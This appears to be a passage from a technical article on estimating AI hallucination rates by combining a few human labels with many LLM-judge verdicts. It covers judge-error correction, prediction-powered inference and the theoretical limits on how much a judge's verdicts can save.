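Reusing labels from one generator to correct the rate of another is riskier. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* compares two models on biology questions, where Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Correcting both models' results with shared judge error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers. Youden's J, the denominator of the correction, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, and dividing by a small number magnifies every error. The paper recommends reporting J for each model before relying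 on a corrected comparison.

No correction can work if the detector's flags are unrelated to the errors. *Catching One in Five* describes an automated food-ordering agent whose quality gate flagged none of 100 conversations in which people found 23 defects. In a later set of 220 conversations, the judge behind the gate noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks, and it passed them all. With recall and the false positive rate both at zero, the correction formula divides zero by zero.

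### Combining a few labels with many verdicts

A safer approach starts from the human labels and uses the detector only to adjust for luck in the sample. Suppose people find 12 hallucinations in 200 random responses, a rate of 6%, and the detector flagged 15% of those 200 but only 13.5% of a much larger set. The sample probably contains slightly too many suspect responses, so the estimate should be a little under 6%. Prediction-powered inference, the general name for such methods, computes

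estimate = human rate + λ × (flagged share overall − flagged share in the sample)

The original version sets λ to 1, which gives an estimate of 4.5% here. A later version chooses the λ that minimises the variance, which is about 0.28 for this detector and gives an estimate of 5.6%. In theory, choosing λ this way never makes the estimate less precise than one from the human labels alone. Setting λ to 1 here would give about twice the variance of that labels-only estimate.

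*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that no unbiased method can do better than this one when the verdicts are binary and the method treats the judge as a black box. Even with unlimited verdicts, the method gains no more than it would from multiplying the number of human labels by 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the human labels and the verdicts. The table applies their formula to a detector with a recall of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1.

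| Prevalence | ρ² | What 200 labels are worth with the detector's help |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.49 | 396 |
| 5% | 0.20 | 250 |
| 1% | 0.05 | 211 |

The detector is the same in every row, but its flags say less about the true rate when hallucinations are rare.

Dorner and colleagues' main result is that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, ρ² can't exceed one half, so its verdicts can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half. A judge can easily fall under this limit when the generator is good. If 95% of the generator's responses are correct, a judge that caught all 50 hallucinations in 1,000 responses but raised 50 false alarms would be only as accurate as the generator. Its verdicts would make the human labels as informative as only 1.9 times as many labels.

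The gains in the experiments mostly stayed below the limit, even where the theory allowed larger ones. On MMLU, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Having Llama 3.1 405B give a probability instead of a verdict increased the gain, but not above two for models of similar or greater strength. The limit rises when judging is easier than answering. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the generator could reduce the number of labels needed by up to three quarters. A judge with web access or a verified reference may well be that accurate.

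The limit applies to unbiased estimates, and a method that accepts a little bias can be more accurate overall. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) chooses the failure rate, recall and false positive rate that together make all the observed labels and verdicts most probable. It restricts recall and the false positive rate to 75% credible intervals, which come from the human labels and narrow as the number of labels grows. For the random sample of 200, with 8 of 10 hallucinations caught and 19 of 190 correct responses flagged, the method would keep recall between about 60% and 88% and the false positive rate between 8% and 13%.

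In tests on toxic comments and unsafe responses, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the best methods without bounds, which is equivalent to having about 10% more labels. Grouping the responses by the judge's confidence and fitting each group separately reduced the error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce. Shen and colleagues didn't test hallucinations, and their theory covers fixed values for the two rates, not intervals estimated from the same labels.

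Their analysis also shows that if a developer fixes recall and the false positive rate at slightly wrong values, more data doesn't remove the resulting bias. At a prevalence of 5%, an error in the false positive rate biases the estimate 19 times as much as an equal error in recall, so labels on correct responses improve the estimate most.
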